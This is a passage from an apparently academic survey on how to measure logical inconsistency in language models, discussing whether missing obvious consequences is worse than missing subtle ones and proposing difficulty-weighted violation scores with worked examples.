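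Field also considers a version that replaces the word "obvious" with a list of simple rules. The norm then applies only to conclusions that follow by a single application of one of these rules. Someone who accepts the premises of a long proof ought to take the first step, and ought to take the second only once they have taken the first. They have no obligation to accept the final conclusion straight away.

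But the number of steps is only part of what makes a proof hard. People can hardly think "A and B" without also thinking A. The step from "everything is F" to "this particular thing is F" is just as obvious once someone mentions the thing, but a person can believe the premise without thinking of that thing. Field thinks that most hard proofs depend on finding the right instance. Similarly, in the 391 example, anyone who believes that 391 is prime is committed to the claim that 17 doesn't divide it. Checking this takes one division, but they first have to think of 17.

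The condition that the statements be "in question" also matters for tests on language models. In a cross-query test, each conversation raises only one of the four statements about robins, so it is doubtful that a model breaks Field's norm when it denies the conclusion, however obvious the entailment is. The model never receives the four statements together, although one could argue that the evaluator puts them all in question over the course of the test. This doubt does not arise when a model affirms 17 × 23 = 391 and calls 391 prime in the same conversation.

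### What an easy miss reveals

One can also argue that easy misses matter more without appealing to obligations. If most competent reasoners make an inference, missing it is surprising and is strong evidence about the reasoner. Suppose a careful model misses 1% of easy inferences and 60% of hard ones, while a careless model misses 20% and 90%. An evaluator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be either kind should be about 95% confident that it is careless after seeing it miss an easy inference, but only 60% confident after seeing it miss a hard one instead.

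Successes, unlike failures, are more informative on hard inferences than on easy ones. After a success on a hard inference, the evaluator should be 80% confident that the model is careful, compared with 55% after a success on an easy one. A test of only easy inferences would therefore often be uninformative, since even the careless model gets 80% of them right.

Random slips weaken the argument. If they add five percentage points to both models' error rates on easy inferences, an easy miss raises the evaluator's confidence that the model is careless to only 81%. The evaluator needs repeated samples to tell a slip from a stable failure.

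It can also be hard to tell why someone missed an easy consequence. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes Jones, who proves at different stages of a long derivation that a = b and that b = c. Later Jones wonders whether a = c and can't tell. Jones still believes both equations, but they don't come to mind together. In a second example, Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol, yet holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. Cherniak suggests that Smith thinks of the match as a source of light, so it doesn't come to mind that the match can ignite things.

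He finds the same pattern in science. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there, but they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacterial growth.

These people could all have drawn the inference if they had thought of the premises together. Missing an easy inference is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but it may reveal little about the cause. If a model rejects the conclusion that no robin is an insect, an evaluator can put the three premises in the prompt and ask again. If the model then accepts the conclusion, it probably had trouble recalling the premises.

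For some questions, missing a subtle consequence can be more informative than missing an easy one. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model checks a claim before asserting it, the model that calls 391 prime without looking for a factor provides better evidence. The model that already had the factors failed to use them, which is a different problem.

### Equal departures and unequal excuses

The case against ranking the two faults judges both models by an ideal standard. Both hold the same false belief about 391, which contradicts the rules of arithmetic, so the logicians' measure of inconsistency gave them the same value. In *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, De Benedetto and Marra (2024) defend this kind of equal treatment. They hold that all valid inferences are equally sound, so logic always obliges people to accept the conclusion. But people also ought to save time, effort,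 attention and memory, and to preserve their core beliefs. These norms are independent of logic and often conflict with it.

De Benedetto and Marra call the obligation from logic *prima facie*, which means that it determines what someone ought to do unless another obligation outweighs it. An outweighed obligation still applies, so someone who skips a visit they had a duty to make because of a more urgent duty acts rightly overall but still violates a duty.

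Applied to 391, this means that both models fall equally short of what logic demands. For the model that had to search for a factor, the effort may have outweighed that demand. Nothing comparable outweighed it for the model that already had the factors, so only that model clearly failed overall. De Benedetto and Marra use the same idea to explain why it seems wrong to believe A and believe B but take no position on "A and B". The inference is usually so easy that nothing outweighs the obligation to make it. Taking no position may be reasonable if the statements are complicated or the person has stored them in different parts of memory.

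De Benedetto and Marra's account explains how missing an easy consequence and missing a subtle one can be equal faults by one standard and unequal by another. But it doesn't show how much difficulty is enough to outweigh logic, because they leave open exactly how the norms trade off. They also allow logic to have more or less weight, depending on how much deductive ability one wants to require. Until someone sets the weights, the account is compatible with almost any ranking.

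It can also lead us to confuse difficulty with doubt. De Benedetto and Marra attribute the preface paradox to limited attention. On their account, an author can keep three simple sentences in mind and ought to believe all three are true, but nobody can do this with a thousand sentences. But even an author with unlimited attention should expect an error somewhere in a long book, because many small doubts add up.

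### Contradictions that users can't see

A subtle contradiction may do more harm than an obvious one because the user is less likely to notice it. If an assistant says that a shop opens every day and then says that it closes on Sundays, the user will probably notice and check. If the assistant draws up twelve rules for a staff rota that can't all be followed, the user may find out only when nobody arrives for a shift. Someone who cares mainly about harm might therefore count subtle contradictions more heavily.

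But Smith's match shows that missing an easy inference can be disastrous. The damage depends on what someone does with the false belief, which may have little to do with how difficult the inference was. An obvious contradiction also warns only users who see both statements. If a model says that 17 × 23 = 391 in one conversation and calls 391 prime in another, a user who sees only the second gets no warning. People may also check answers less carefully when the question seems easy, because they expect the model to get it right. The benchmarks described earlier don't settle this, because they record models' answers but not what users notice.

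### Difficulty for whom?

So far "easy" has mostly meant easy for humans, but Cherniak says that the standard of feasibility depends on the particular reasoner's psychology. What is hard for humans can be a poor guide to what is hard for models, even if models are nothing like Evnine's creature with the reversed order. In Lin and colleagues' tests, o4-mini made few mistakes on comparisons that could require adding up 19 distances, which many people would find tedious and error-prone. GPT-5.2 inferred $A_{15}$ from "$A_{16}$ or $A_{15}$" in a proof, a mistake few people would make if they saw the step on its own.

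People don't always find logically simple inferences easy either. In most logic textbooks, "A or B" follows from A in one step. Evnine cites research in which many people refused to make this inference even after coaching, so he excludes it from the abilities that every rational creature must have.

An evaluator could instead measure difficulty relative to the model under test. This suits diagnosis, because a miss is surprising only if that model usually makes such inferences. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because a model that found modus ponens hard would be penalized less for each failure to apply it, and the weakest reasoners would be scored most leniently. MacFarlane raised a similar worry about principles that reward ignorance. A fair comparison needs the same difficulty scale for every model.

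### Ranking the two errors about 391

The table compares the two errors in each of the four senses. It supposes that a user sees the whole conversation in each case.

| Sense of "greater fault" | Which error is greater? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Further from the ideal | Neither | Both models hold the same belief, which contradicts arithmetic |
| More blameworthy | Calling 391 prime after affirming the product | Seeing the mistake takes one step instead of a search |
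| More diagnostic | Usually calling 391 prime after affirming the product | Competent reasoners seldom make this mistake |
| More harmful | Probably calling 391 prime without looking for a factor | The user has no product on the screen to give the mistake away |

Each row depends on some assumptions. In the first row, for example, an evaluator might measure distance from the ideal by counting true and false beliefs. If the other model had no opinion about 17 × 23, the model that affirmed the product would be slightly closer to the ideal because it has one more true belief, even though it made the error that most people consider worse.

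The entry for harm could also change. A user who sees only the final answer is in the same position after either error. If the model's failure to use its own results is widespread, it could cause more damage in later conversations than an occasional unchecked claim about primes.

### Faults without blame

The case for treating easy misses as worse is strongest when "worse" means "more blameworthy", but this is also the hardest sense to apply to a model. Blaming someone normally assumes that they could understand what they ought to do and act accordingly. A consistency test can't establish this about a model, because it records only the model's answers. We can blame developers for releasing a model without adequate testing, but that is a judgement about their conduct, not the model's reasoning.

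Some of the purposes of blame don't require responsibility. Steinberger notes that we appraise other people partly to decide how far to trust what they tell us. For that, it helps to know whether a false belief came from careless thinking or bad luck. An evaluator can similarly ask whether a model lacked an ability or failed to use it, and a model can fail to use an ability without being responsible for the failure.

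We can also measure a model's distance from the ideal without assuming that the model is responsible for its failures, but this distance gives no reason to count a missed easy consequence more heavily than a missed subtle one. Reasons to do so have to come from diagnosing the failures or from the harm they cause, and these can favour opposite weights. A developer who wants to find out why a model fails to use information it has should concentrate on the easy consequences it misses. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model's advice may care more about the contradictions its staff would overlook.

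## How can the difficulty of a derivation be measured?

An evaluator needs a measure of difficulty to say that one consequence is easier to see than another. The measure could be based on a property of the derivation, such as its number of steps, or on how often people or models fail to make the inference. These measures give different results even for very simple examples.

### Counting steps

The most obvious measure is the number of steps in the shortest derivation, but this number depends on what counts as one step. For example, "the ground is wet" follows from "if the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining" and "it is raining". If $A$ stands for "the ground is wet" and $B$ for "it is raining", this inference derives $A$ from $\neg A \to \neg B$ and $B$. It takes one step if a logician adopts this pattern as a rule.

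A *Hilbert system* has only one rule, modus ponens, and a few templates for statements that a proof may use at any point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, the paper behind ProofGrid, uses a version with three templates, including $p \to (q \to p)$ and $(\neg p \to \neg q) \to ((\neg p \to q) \to p)$. In this system the inference about rain takes five steps:

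1. $(\neg A \to \neg B) \to ((\neg A \to B) \to A)$, from the second template
2. $(\neg A \to B) \to A$, from the first premise and line 1
3. $B \to (\neg A \to B)$, from the first template
4. $\neg A \to B$, from the second premise and line 3
5. $A$, from lines 4 and 2

Proofs get longer still without premises. Eight of ten leading models proved the formula $(\neg A \to \neg B) \to (B \to A)$ in this system, and each proof took 19 lines. By contrast, the ProofGrid task in which models made so many elementary mistakes accepts any step that follows from at most five earlier statements. Under that rule, the inferences about rain and robins take one step each, although the one about robins took two when we first went through it.

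The rules also affect how hard a proof is to write. ProofGrid includes 200 problems for the Hilbert system, most of them from the same source as an earlier set in *natural deduction*, which has separate rules for each connective and allows temporary assumptions. Although the Hilbert problems were shorter on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 12% of them, compared with 94% of the natural deduction set. The conclusions were presumably no less obvious, but the proofs were much more laborious to write out.

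Step counts are more useful once an evaluator has fixed the rules. Models' success rates in the Hilbert system fell as the proofs got longer, and GPT-5 similarly did worse in *LogiConBench* when the path between statements was long. But the shortest proof can be hard to find. For the formula $\neg A \to (A \to B)$, four models wrote proofs of 25 lines, while GPT-5.1 wrote one of 89. The length of a known proof is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

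Step counts also ignore the effort of finding a proof. The proof that 391 is not prime takes two steps: 17 × 23 = 391, and a product of two smaller whole numbers is not prime. But someone who tries the primes in order needs seven divisions to find the factor 17. Showing by trial division that 397 is prime takes eight divisions, by the primes from 2 to 19, and gives a much longer proof.

Length also doesn't explain why some contradictions are easy to overlook. *LogiConBench* includes hard cases in which a contradictory list of verdicts differs from a consistent one in a single place. Frontier models' accuracy at spotting contradictions fell to around 80% on these cases.

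### Counting nested assumptions

Some short derivations are hard because they require supposing something that the premises don't state. In a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) reports that over 80% of people get this wrong, and that most of them answer that it cannot be determined. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If Anne is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and he is married.

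The puzzle leaves open whether Anne is married, so the solver has to suppose first that she is and then that she isn't. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, call such a supposition *virtual information*, because the reasoner uses it temporarily although the premises don't contain it. They propose a series of logics that differ in how many suppositions a reasoner may nest inside one another.

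At depth 0, the reasoner can use only the information it has. For example, it can infer "p" from "p and q", or "q" from "p or q" and "not p". At depth 1, it may also suppose first that some statement is true and then that it is false, and keep whatever follows in both cases. At depth 2, it may split each of those cases again, and so on. Anything derivable at one depth is derivable at every greater depth, and every valid inference of propositional logic is derivable at some depth. The puzzle about Anne has depth 1, and the robin contradiction has depth 0 because the solver never had to try out a value.

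Each nested supposition can double the number of cases to work through, so $k$ nested suppositions can produce $2^k$ cases, which is 32 for five suppositions and 1,024 for ten. At depth 0, with no suppositions, a program can decide whether a conclusion follows in a time that grows at most with the square of the size of the problem.

D'Agostino and Floridi wanted to explain how deduction can teach us anything if the premises of a valid argument already contain the information in its conclusion, a problem that Jaakko Hintikka called the "scandal of deduction". They answer that deduction teaches us something when it needs virtual information. Hintikka had instead proposed that an argument is informative if it introduces new individuals. This fits the 391 example, where the reasoner has to think of 17, a number that the claim "391 is prime" doesn't mention. But as D'Agostino and Floridi object,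 Hintikka's proposal doesn't apply to propositional logic, so it treats the hardest propositional problems as trivial.

Their own measure also gives odd results. A chain of 1,000 conditionals has depth 0, even though it is tiring to follow. The obvious truth "Either it is raining or it isn't" has depth 1, the same as a puzzle that most people fail, because a reasoner at depth 0 can't derive anything without premises.

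### Computing cost

One could instead measure how much work a computer has to do, including the search, but that depends on the program as well as the inference. To show that 391 is not prime, a program that tries the primes in order needs seven divisions. Another might divide $2^{390}$ by 391, which by a theorem of Fermat's would leave a remainder of 1 if 391 were prime. The remainder is 285, so this program shows that 391 is not prime without finding a factor. A third program could look the answer up in a table.

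Complexity theory avoids this problem by measuring how the running time of the best possible program grows as problems get larger. It therefore applies to whole families of problems, and we can't use it to measure how hard it is to see that 391 in particular is not prime.

Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, use complexity to test formal theories of knowledge, which contain assertions like "the agent knows F". An agent passes the test, and so is *not* logically omniscient, if a program can take any valid assertion of this kind and find a proof of F in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the assertion's length. Agents fail the test in the major logics of knowledge and belief, because a short assertion can attribute knowledge of something whose proof is very hard to find.

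Artemov and Kuznets found that agents pass the test if the theory is a *justification logic*, where assertions have the form "t is a justification for F". Harder conclusions need longer justifications, which make the assertions longer. Similarly, "391 is not prime because it is 17 × 23" is longer than "391 is not prime", but the listener doesn't have to search for the factors. The test only separates theories that assume omniscience from those that don't, so an evaluator would need a finer measure to rank individual contradictions.

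The table compares three inferences by the features discussed so far.

| Inference | Steps | Nested suppositions | What the reasoner has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of 1,000 conditionals | 1,000 | 0 | Nothing, since each step leads to the next |
| Solving the puzzle about Anne | A few | 1 | The right supposition |
| Showing that 391 is not prime | 2 | 0 | A factor |

The chain is hardest by number of steps, and the puzzle is hardest by depth. Neither measure explains why anyone would miss that 391 is not prime.

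### What people find hard

Psychologists have tried to predict difficulty from the rules that an inference requires. In the 1980s, Martin Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain gave each rule a weight, based on how hard people found problems that involved it. They predicted the difficulty of a new problem by adding up the weights of the rules in its derivation. Lance Rips built a computer model that searches for proofs but, like a person, sometimes fails to have a rule available. If a problem has only one derivation, uses each rule once, and rules are available independently of one another, the probability of finding the derivation is

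$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{r} a_r,$$

where $a_r$ is the probability that rule $r$ is available. The two approaches are closely related, because taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which each rule has the weight $-\log a_r$.

Suppose a person can use modus ponens 95% of the time but can reason from a supposition only 60% of the time. They will find a derivation that requires both about 57% of the time. A plain step count can't show this because it treats all rules alike. Both accounts fitted people's performance on short propositional problems well, but the weights come from particular groups of people and problems and may not hold for long arguments or other reasoners.

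People also accept conclusions that don't follow, which is hard to explain if their only failing is that valid rules are sometimes unavailable to them. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about card players. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. In one experiment, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if the second alternative is the true one.

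The example comes from the *erotetic theory of reasoning*, which holds that people treat an "or" statement as a question and new information as an answer to it. Sally's king matches the first alternative, so people drop the second alternative too early. On this theory, difficulty depends on which alternatives the premises draw attention to, and even on the order of the premises, although the order doesn't change what follows from them.

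### Counting failures

An evaluator can also leave theories of reasoning aside and record which questions test-takers get wrong. A raw failure rate depends on who took the test. *Item response theory*, which exam designers use, tries to separate the two by estimating the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

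$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is its *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

ProofGrid applies this formula to the results of 24 language models. For one proof-writing problem, the estimates are $a = 1.53$ and $b = 1.19$. Gemini 3 Pro, with an ability of about 1.2 on this task, had roughly an even chance of solving it. Grok 3, at about −1.0, had a 3% chance. The problem is therefore more useful for measuring models near Gemini 3 Pro's level, since weaker models nearly always fail it.

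These numbers are meaningful only relative to the models that produced them. ProofGrid sets the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so if an evaluator replaced the weakest models with stronger ones, the same problem would get a lower difficulty. The estimates are also noisy, because ProofGrid estimates two parameters for each problem from only 24 results. Its fitting method limits extreme values, which helps but cannot make up for having so few results.

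For easy inferences, a more serious problem is that ProofGrid drops every problem that all the models solved, as well as those that none did. If every model solves a problem, the results show that it is easy for them but not how easy. The inferences that would seem most embarrassing to miss may therefore have no difficulty estimate. An evaluator would need many more repetitions, or weaker models, to distinguish an inference that models miss once in a hundred attempts from one they miss once in ten thousand.

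The formula also assumes that a single ability explains the results, and that once we know a model's ability, its success on one problem doesn't help predict its success on another. ProofGrid questions whether this holds for problems that share a hidden structure, since a model that knows the right trick will solve many of them together. For the task with such problems, it fits separate estimates for each family of problems. Ability also varies between tasks. GPT-5.2 ranked third of the 24 models at restoring masked parts of proofs but eighth at checking proofs.

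### Asking the model, or looking inside it

The easiest way to measure difficulty is to ask the model how hard an inference is. The models tested in ProofGrid mostly rated their own invalid steps as easy to judge, which seems reasonable, but self-reports are often unreliable. In another ProofGrid task, where models filled gaps in proofs about equations, many models' stated confidence did not match how often they were right, mostly because they were overconfident.

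An evaluator could instead count how many tokens a model uses before it answers. This requires no extra question, but the count depends partly on how much a model tends to write. ProofGrid compared models' proofs in the Hilbert system on problems that at least three models solved and at least three got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed proofs were on average 3.4 times as long as the shortest correct proof, while GPT-5.1's were 0.6 times as long. These are lengths of finished proofs, not of the reasoning behind them, but they suggest that reasoning length also varies between models. A long answer may mean that the problem was hard for the model, but so may a short one, if the model stopped before solving it.

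A model's activations may also indicate how difficult a problem is. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The highest rank correlation between a probe's predictions and the difficulty ratings was 0.88 for problems from American mathematics competitions and 0.81 for problems from programming contests, both rated from human results. It was only 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems rated from language models' results.

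Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how difficult problems are for humans better than how difficult they are for models. But the human and model labels come from different sets of problems, which weakens the comparison. School arithmetic probably covers a narrower range of difficulty than competition mathematics, so the correlation would be lower whoever supplied the ratings. A direct test would need human and model ratings for the same problems. Lugoloobi and Russell also suggest that the gap may arise because models' results on mathematics problems vary a lot, which makes the ratings based on them noisy.

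They also followed one small model through further training in mathematics. As the model improved, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model-based difficulty became less accurate. When they shifted the same model's activations towards "easy", it solved more problems and rambled less, so the direction affects what the model does. But a probe that predicts a competition rating could still be relying on the topic or style of a problem, and they did not test whether the probe could tell an easy logical consequence from a subtle one.

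### Do people and models find the same inferences hard?

If the inferences that are hard for people were also hard for models, evaluators could use one difficulty scale that no tested model had influenced. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used the erotetic theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicts that people will commit a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. To reduce the chance that models had seen similar problems in training, the researchers set them in invented scenarios, such as an alchemist studying mysterious substances.

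Among more capable models, a larger share of the wrong answers matched the predicted fallacy. The rank correlation between this share and Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users' preferences between models' answers, was 0.36. The share of correct answers averaged 41%, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones. Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models, as it often does in people.

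The study measures what share of a model's errors are human-like, not how often the model makes them, so it does not show that the same things are hard for stronger models and for people. If one model makes 8 human-like mistakes out of 10 and another makes 50 out of 100, the first has the higher share but makes far fewer human-like mistakes. The correlation is also modest, and Richardson, Kearns and colleagues suggest that strong models may have learned fallacies from human texts or from training on human feedback.

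More importantly, committing a fallacy means accepting a conclusion that doesn't follow, whereas the model in the robin example rejects one that does. People and models could fall for the same invalid arguments and still differ in which valid ones they miss. To settle this, someone would have to give people and models the same valid inferences and compare their failure rates on each inference. Until then, human ratings are a reasonable first guess for inferences like those about robins, but a poor guide to the difficulty of long calculations, which models can often do faster and more accurately than people.

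### The easy contradiction inside a long one

The difficulty of deriving a contradiction also depends on what else the reasoner believes. All of these measures leave this out, because they treat difficulty as a property of an inference, or of an inference and a reasoner. A derivation can start from anything the model affirms, so affirming more statements can make the shortest derivation of a contradiction shorter but never longer. The two models that call 391 prime differ in this way.

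An evaluator can often remove this difference by asking more questions. Suppose a model affirms the premises of a derivation and denies the conclusion, and the evaluator gets a yes-or-no answer on every line in between. The first line the model denies can't be a premise, so it must follow by a single rule from earlier lines, all of which the model affirms. However long the derivation is, the model has therefore denied something that follows in one step from statements it affirms.

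Take the model that calls 391 prime without looking for a factor. The evaluator can ask it about each of these lines:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 3 = 51
3. 17 × 23 = 340 + 51
4. 340 + 51 = 391
5. 17 × 23 = 391
6. 391 is not prime

The model denies line 6. If it affirms the other five, it makes the same one-step mistake as the model that had already affirmed the product. If it affirms lines 1 to 4 but denies line 5, its one-step mistake is in the arithmetic. If it rejects a basic fact such as line 2, the evaluator can derive that line from simpler ones, like 17 + 17 = 34 and 34 + 17 = 51.

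Most capable models would affirm 17 × 23 = 391 if asked. If we count the verdicts a model *would* give as elicited beliefs, both models have the same beliefs about 391 and contradict themselves equally directly. They differ in whether the product had come up. The first model's contradiction was hard to find because finding it required choosing the right question, and in this test the evaluator makes that choice for the model by asking about 17.

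Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, point out that we expect a rational agent to make simple inferences, but complex inferences almost always consist of simple ones. An agent required to make every simple inference, including those from its earlier results, would have to be logically omniscient. They conclude that a solution has to be quantitative. An agent may be able to take any one step but unable to take a million, or to guess which million to take.

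For an evaluator, finding the step where a model contradicts itself is much easier than finding the derivation. Suppose the model affirms the first line and denies the last, and each line follows from the one before it and from premises that the model affirms. The evaluator asks about the middle line. If the model affirms it, there is a contradictory step in the second half, and if the model denies it, there is one in the first half. Repeating this on the chosen half finds a one-step contradiction in a chain of 1,000 steps after ten questions.

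The argument requires the model to affirm or deny every line. If a model affirms line 4, answers "I don't know" to line 5, and denies line 6, its only contradiction may span two steps, because its answer to line 5 is a gap in closure rather than a denial. Forcing the model to choose would produce a one-step contradiction somewhere, but that contradiction may come from treating a guess as a belief. Forcing a choice can also turn a small and perhaps justified drop in credence, from 0.51 on one line to 0.49 on the next, into an affirmation followed by a denial.

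Lines that depend on a temporary assumption cause a different problem. In the puzzle about Anne, a solver who assumes that she is married isn't claiming that she is, so the evaluator can't simply ask whether what follows is true. The question has to include the assumption: "If Anne is married, is a married person looking at an unmarried person?" A model that says yes both to this and to the same question with Anne unmarried contradicts itself in one step if it then answers no to the puzzle. But with several nested assumptions, each question becomes a long conditional, and a single step between two of them may be hard to follow. A Hilbert proof avoids temporary assumptions, but only by using lines like $B \to (\neg A \to B)$, which few people would find natural.

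Random slips also become more likely as the number of questions grows, so the evaluator should ask again about the first line the model denies, and about the lines from which it follows, before concluding that the model's beliefs conflict there.

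## How could a consistency score take difficulty into account?

An evaluator can make missed easy consequences count for more by giving each violation a *difficulty weight*, a factor that is larger when the missed derivation is easier. None of the language model benchmarks described so far does this, and no published score seems to, though some weight contradictions by other features.

### What published scores weight

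The logicians' measure that divides the weight of each contradiction by the number of statements in it comes closest to taking difficulty into account. Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, justify the division with the example of a lottery. Suppose someone believes that one of the tickets will win, but also that each individual ticket will lose. These beliefs conflict badly if there are two or three tickets, but Hunter and Konieczny see almost no conflict if there are millions.

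They divide the blame equally, so each of the $k$ statements in a clash gets $1/k$ and the shares add up to 1 however many tickets there are. In *A general framework for measuring inconsistency through minimal inconsistent sets*, Mu, Liu and Jin (2011) object that a clash among a million statements then contains as much conflict as a clash between two, which contradicts the intuition about the lottery. The formula in *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* avoids this because it counts the whole clash as $1/k$. Someone with these beliefs about ten tickets has eleven beliefs and a score of 1/11.

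However, adding tickets makes each belief more reasonable without making the contradiction harder to see. Dividing by size therefore accounts for doubts that add up over many premises, but not for the difficulty of a derivation.

*How to Decrease and Resolve Inconsistency of a Knowledge Base?* (Doder and Vesic, 2015) reports the philosopher Roy Sorensen's proposal that one inconsistent set of statements is better than another if its shortest derivation of a contradiction requires more of its members. This comparison counts statements instead of steps, and it can favour the more obvious contradiction. Suppose the rules of arithmetic count as background. If one model affirms both 17 × 23 = 391 and "391 is prime", the shortest derivation of a contradiction uses two of its beliefs. If another calls 391 prime without looking for a factor, the derivation uses only that belief and a calculation.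 Sorensen's comparison then seems to rate the first model as better, even though it had the factors.

Among scores for language models, one used by Salla and colleagues depends on when a contradiction appears. It is the share of steps at which the answers so far can all be true. If the clash appears at the last of four answers, the score is 3/4, and if it appears at the second, the score is 1/4. Paleka and colleagues grade contradictions by size. If $A$ entails $B$ but a model gives $A$ the higher probability, one of their metrics is

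$$v = \frac{P(A) - P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)(1-P(A)) + P(B)(1-P(B)) + \beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. Ignoring $\beta$, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30 give 1.28, while 0.55 and 0.50 give only 0.07. But the metric gives the same value to an obvious entailment and a subtle one if the probabilities are the same.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, models rated how hard each rejected step was to judge, but the Epistemic Stability Index doesn't use these ratings. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* reports that violation rates vary with the depth of reasoning. An evaluator would need separate rates of this kind to compute a weighted score.

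### A weighted violation rate

Let $v_i$ be 1 if a model breaks constraint $i$ and 0 if it satisfies it, and let $w_i$ be the difficulty weight of that constraint. The weighted violation rate is

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where both sums cover only the constraints that apply. If all the weights are equal, this is the conditional violation rate that Li and colleagues defined. Doubling every weight changes nothing, so only the ratios between weights matter.

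Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 constraints that take one step to derive and 100 that take eight, and that all of them apply to both models. Model A breaks 10 of each kind. Model B breaks 2 one-step constraints and 30 eight-step ones. With equal weights, A has a violation rate of 10% (20/200) and B has 16% (32/200). If each constraint's weight is 1 divided by its number of steps, the rates are

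$$V_A = \frac{10 + 10/8}{100 + 100/8} = 10\%, \qquad V_B = \frac{2 + 30/8}{100 + 100/8} \approx 5.1\%.$$

Model B now looks about twice as consistent as model A, although neither model's answers have changed. Model A's rate is 10% whatever the weights, because it breaks the same share of constraints at both levels. Model B's rate is also 10% if an eight-step violation counts 0.4 times as much as a one-step violation. B looks more consistent than A if eight-step violations count for less than that, and less consistent if they count for more.

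The table applies several schemes to the two models. Only equal weighting is a published way to score consistency. The others are illustrations made for this comparison.

| Scheme | Status | Weight of a one-step violation | Weight of an eight-step violation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Published | 1 | 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 divided by depth | Illustration | 1 | 0.125 | 10% | 5.1% |
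| Cutoff after five steps | Illustration | 1 | 0 | 10% | 2% |
| Expected success | Illustration | 0.95 | 0.12 | 10% | 5.1% |
| Weight equal to depth | Illustration | 1 | 8 | 10% | 27% |

### Smooth decay with depth

Dividing by depth has the advantage that every contradiction still counts. Eight violations at a depth of eight count as much as one violation at a depth of one. But nothing about consistency requires this formula. The weight could instead fall by 10% with each extra step, which gives an eight-step violation a weight of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. Model B's rate is then 11.1%, slightly worse than A's. If the weight falls by 20% with each extra step, B's rate is 6.9%, which is again better than A's.

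Longer arguments may also be no harder than shorter ones. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests inferences from claims that allow exceptions. Models with over 90% accuracy did not score systematically lower on arguments with more than three premises. But when the prompt contained no solved examples, GPT-4o models scored at or below chance on three inference patterns. A score that gave less weight to errors in longer arguments would underweight mistakes that were no harder to avoid than others.

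### A cutoff at a fixed effort

A score could use a cutoff, so that a violation counts fully if someone could find the contradiction within a fixed amount of effort and doesn't count otherwise. This fits Field's view that only obvious entailments create a requirement of rationality. The evaluator could define the effort as a fixed number of steps or amount of time for a particular program.

ProofGrid used limits of this kind to select problems, though not to weight errors. One family of problems asks for a proof that three colours are not enough to colour a given network so that connected points always differ. ProofGrid kept only the problems that had a proof of fewer than 150 steps in a system called resolution. The researchers also found that different theorem-proving programs produced proofs of very different lengths for the same result, so they tried several programs on each problem and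 required at least one to find a proof of fewer than 300 steps. An evaluator who used a cutoff would similarly have to specify both the program and the limit.

A small change in the cutoff can have a large effect. In the example, any cutoff from one to seven steps gives model B a rate of 2%, while a cutoff of eight steps gives it 16%. If many constraints lie close to the cutoff, the evaluator should report the result for several cutoffs.

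### Weighting by expected success

An evaluator can also weight each violation by the probability that a chosen reference reasoner would have avoided it. The formula from item response theory gives this probability when $\theta$ is set to the reference reasoner's ability. With an ability of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a missed inference of difficulty −2 has a weight of 0.95, and one of difficulty 3 has a weight of 0.12. If the one-step constraints have difficulty −2 and the eight-step constraints have difficulty 3, model B's rate is 5.1%.

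This scheme has a clearer rationale than dividing by depth. It gives a miss more weight when a competent reasoner would rarely make it, and that rarity is also why easy misses are informative about a model. The scheme also doesn't assume that longer derivations are harder.

A scale based on the tested model's own ability is lenient to weak models. Suppose a model violates 10 of 100 constraints of difficulty −2 and 60 of 100 constraints of difficulty 3. Its weighted violation rate is 15.6% if its ability is 1, but only 11.2% if its ability is −1, because violations of the hard constraints then get almost no weight. Comparing models therefore requires one value of $\theta$ for all of them, such as the average ability of a named group of people or models.

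### Counting only inferences the model can draw

A score could also count a violation only if the model, when shown the premises and conclusion together, agrees that the conclusion follows. Each constraint then has a weight of 1 or 0, and the score measures how often the model fails to use an inference it can make. FormInv uses a similar measure, which counts only theorems that the model judged correctly in their standard wording.

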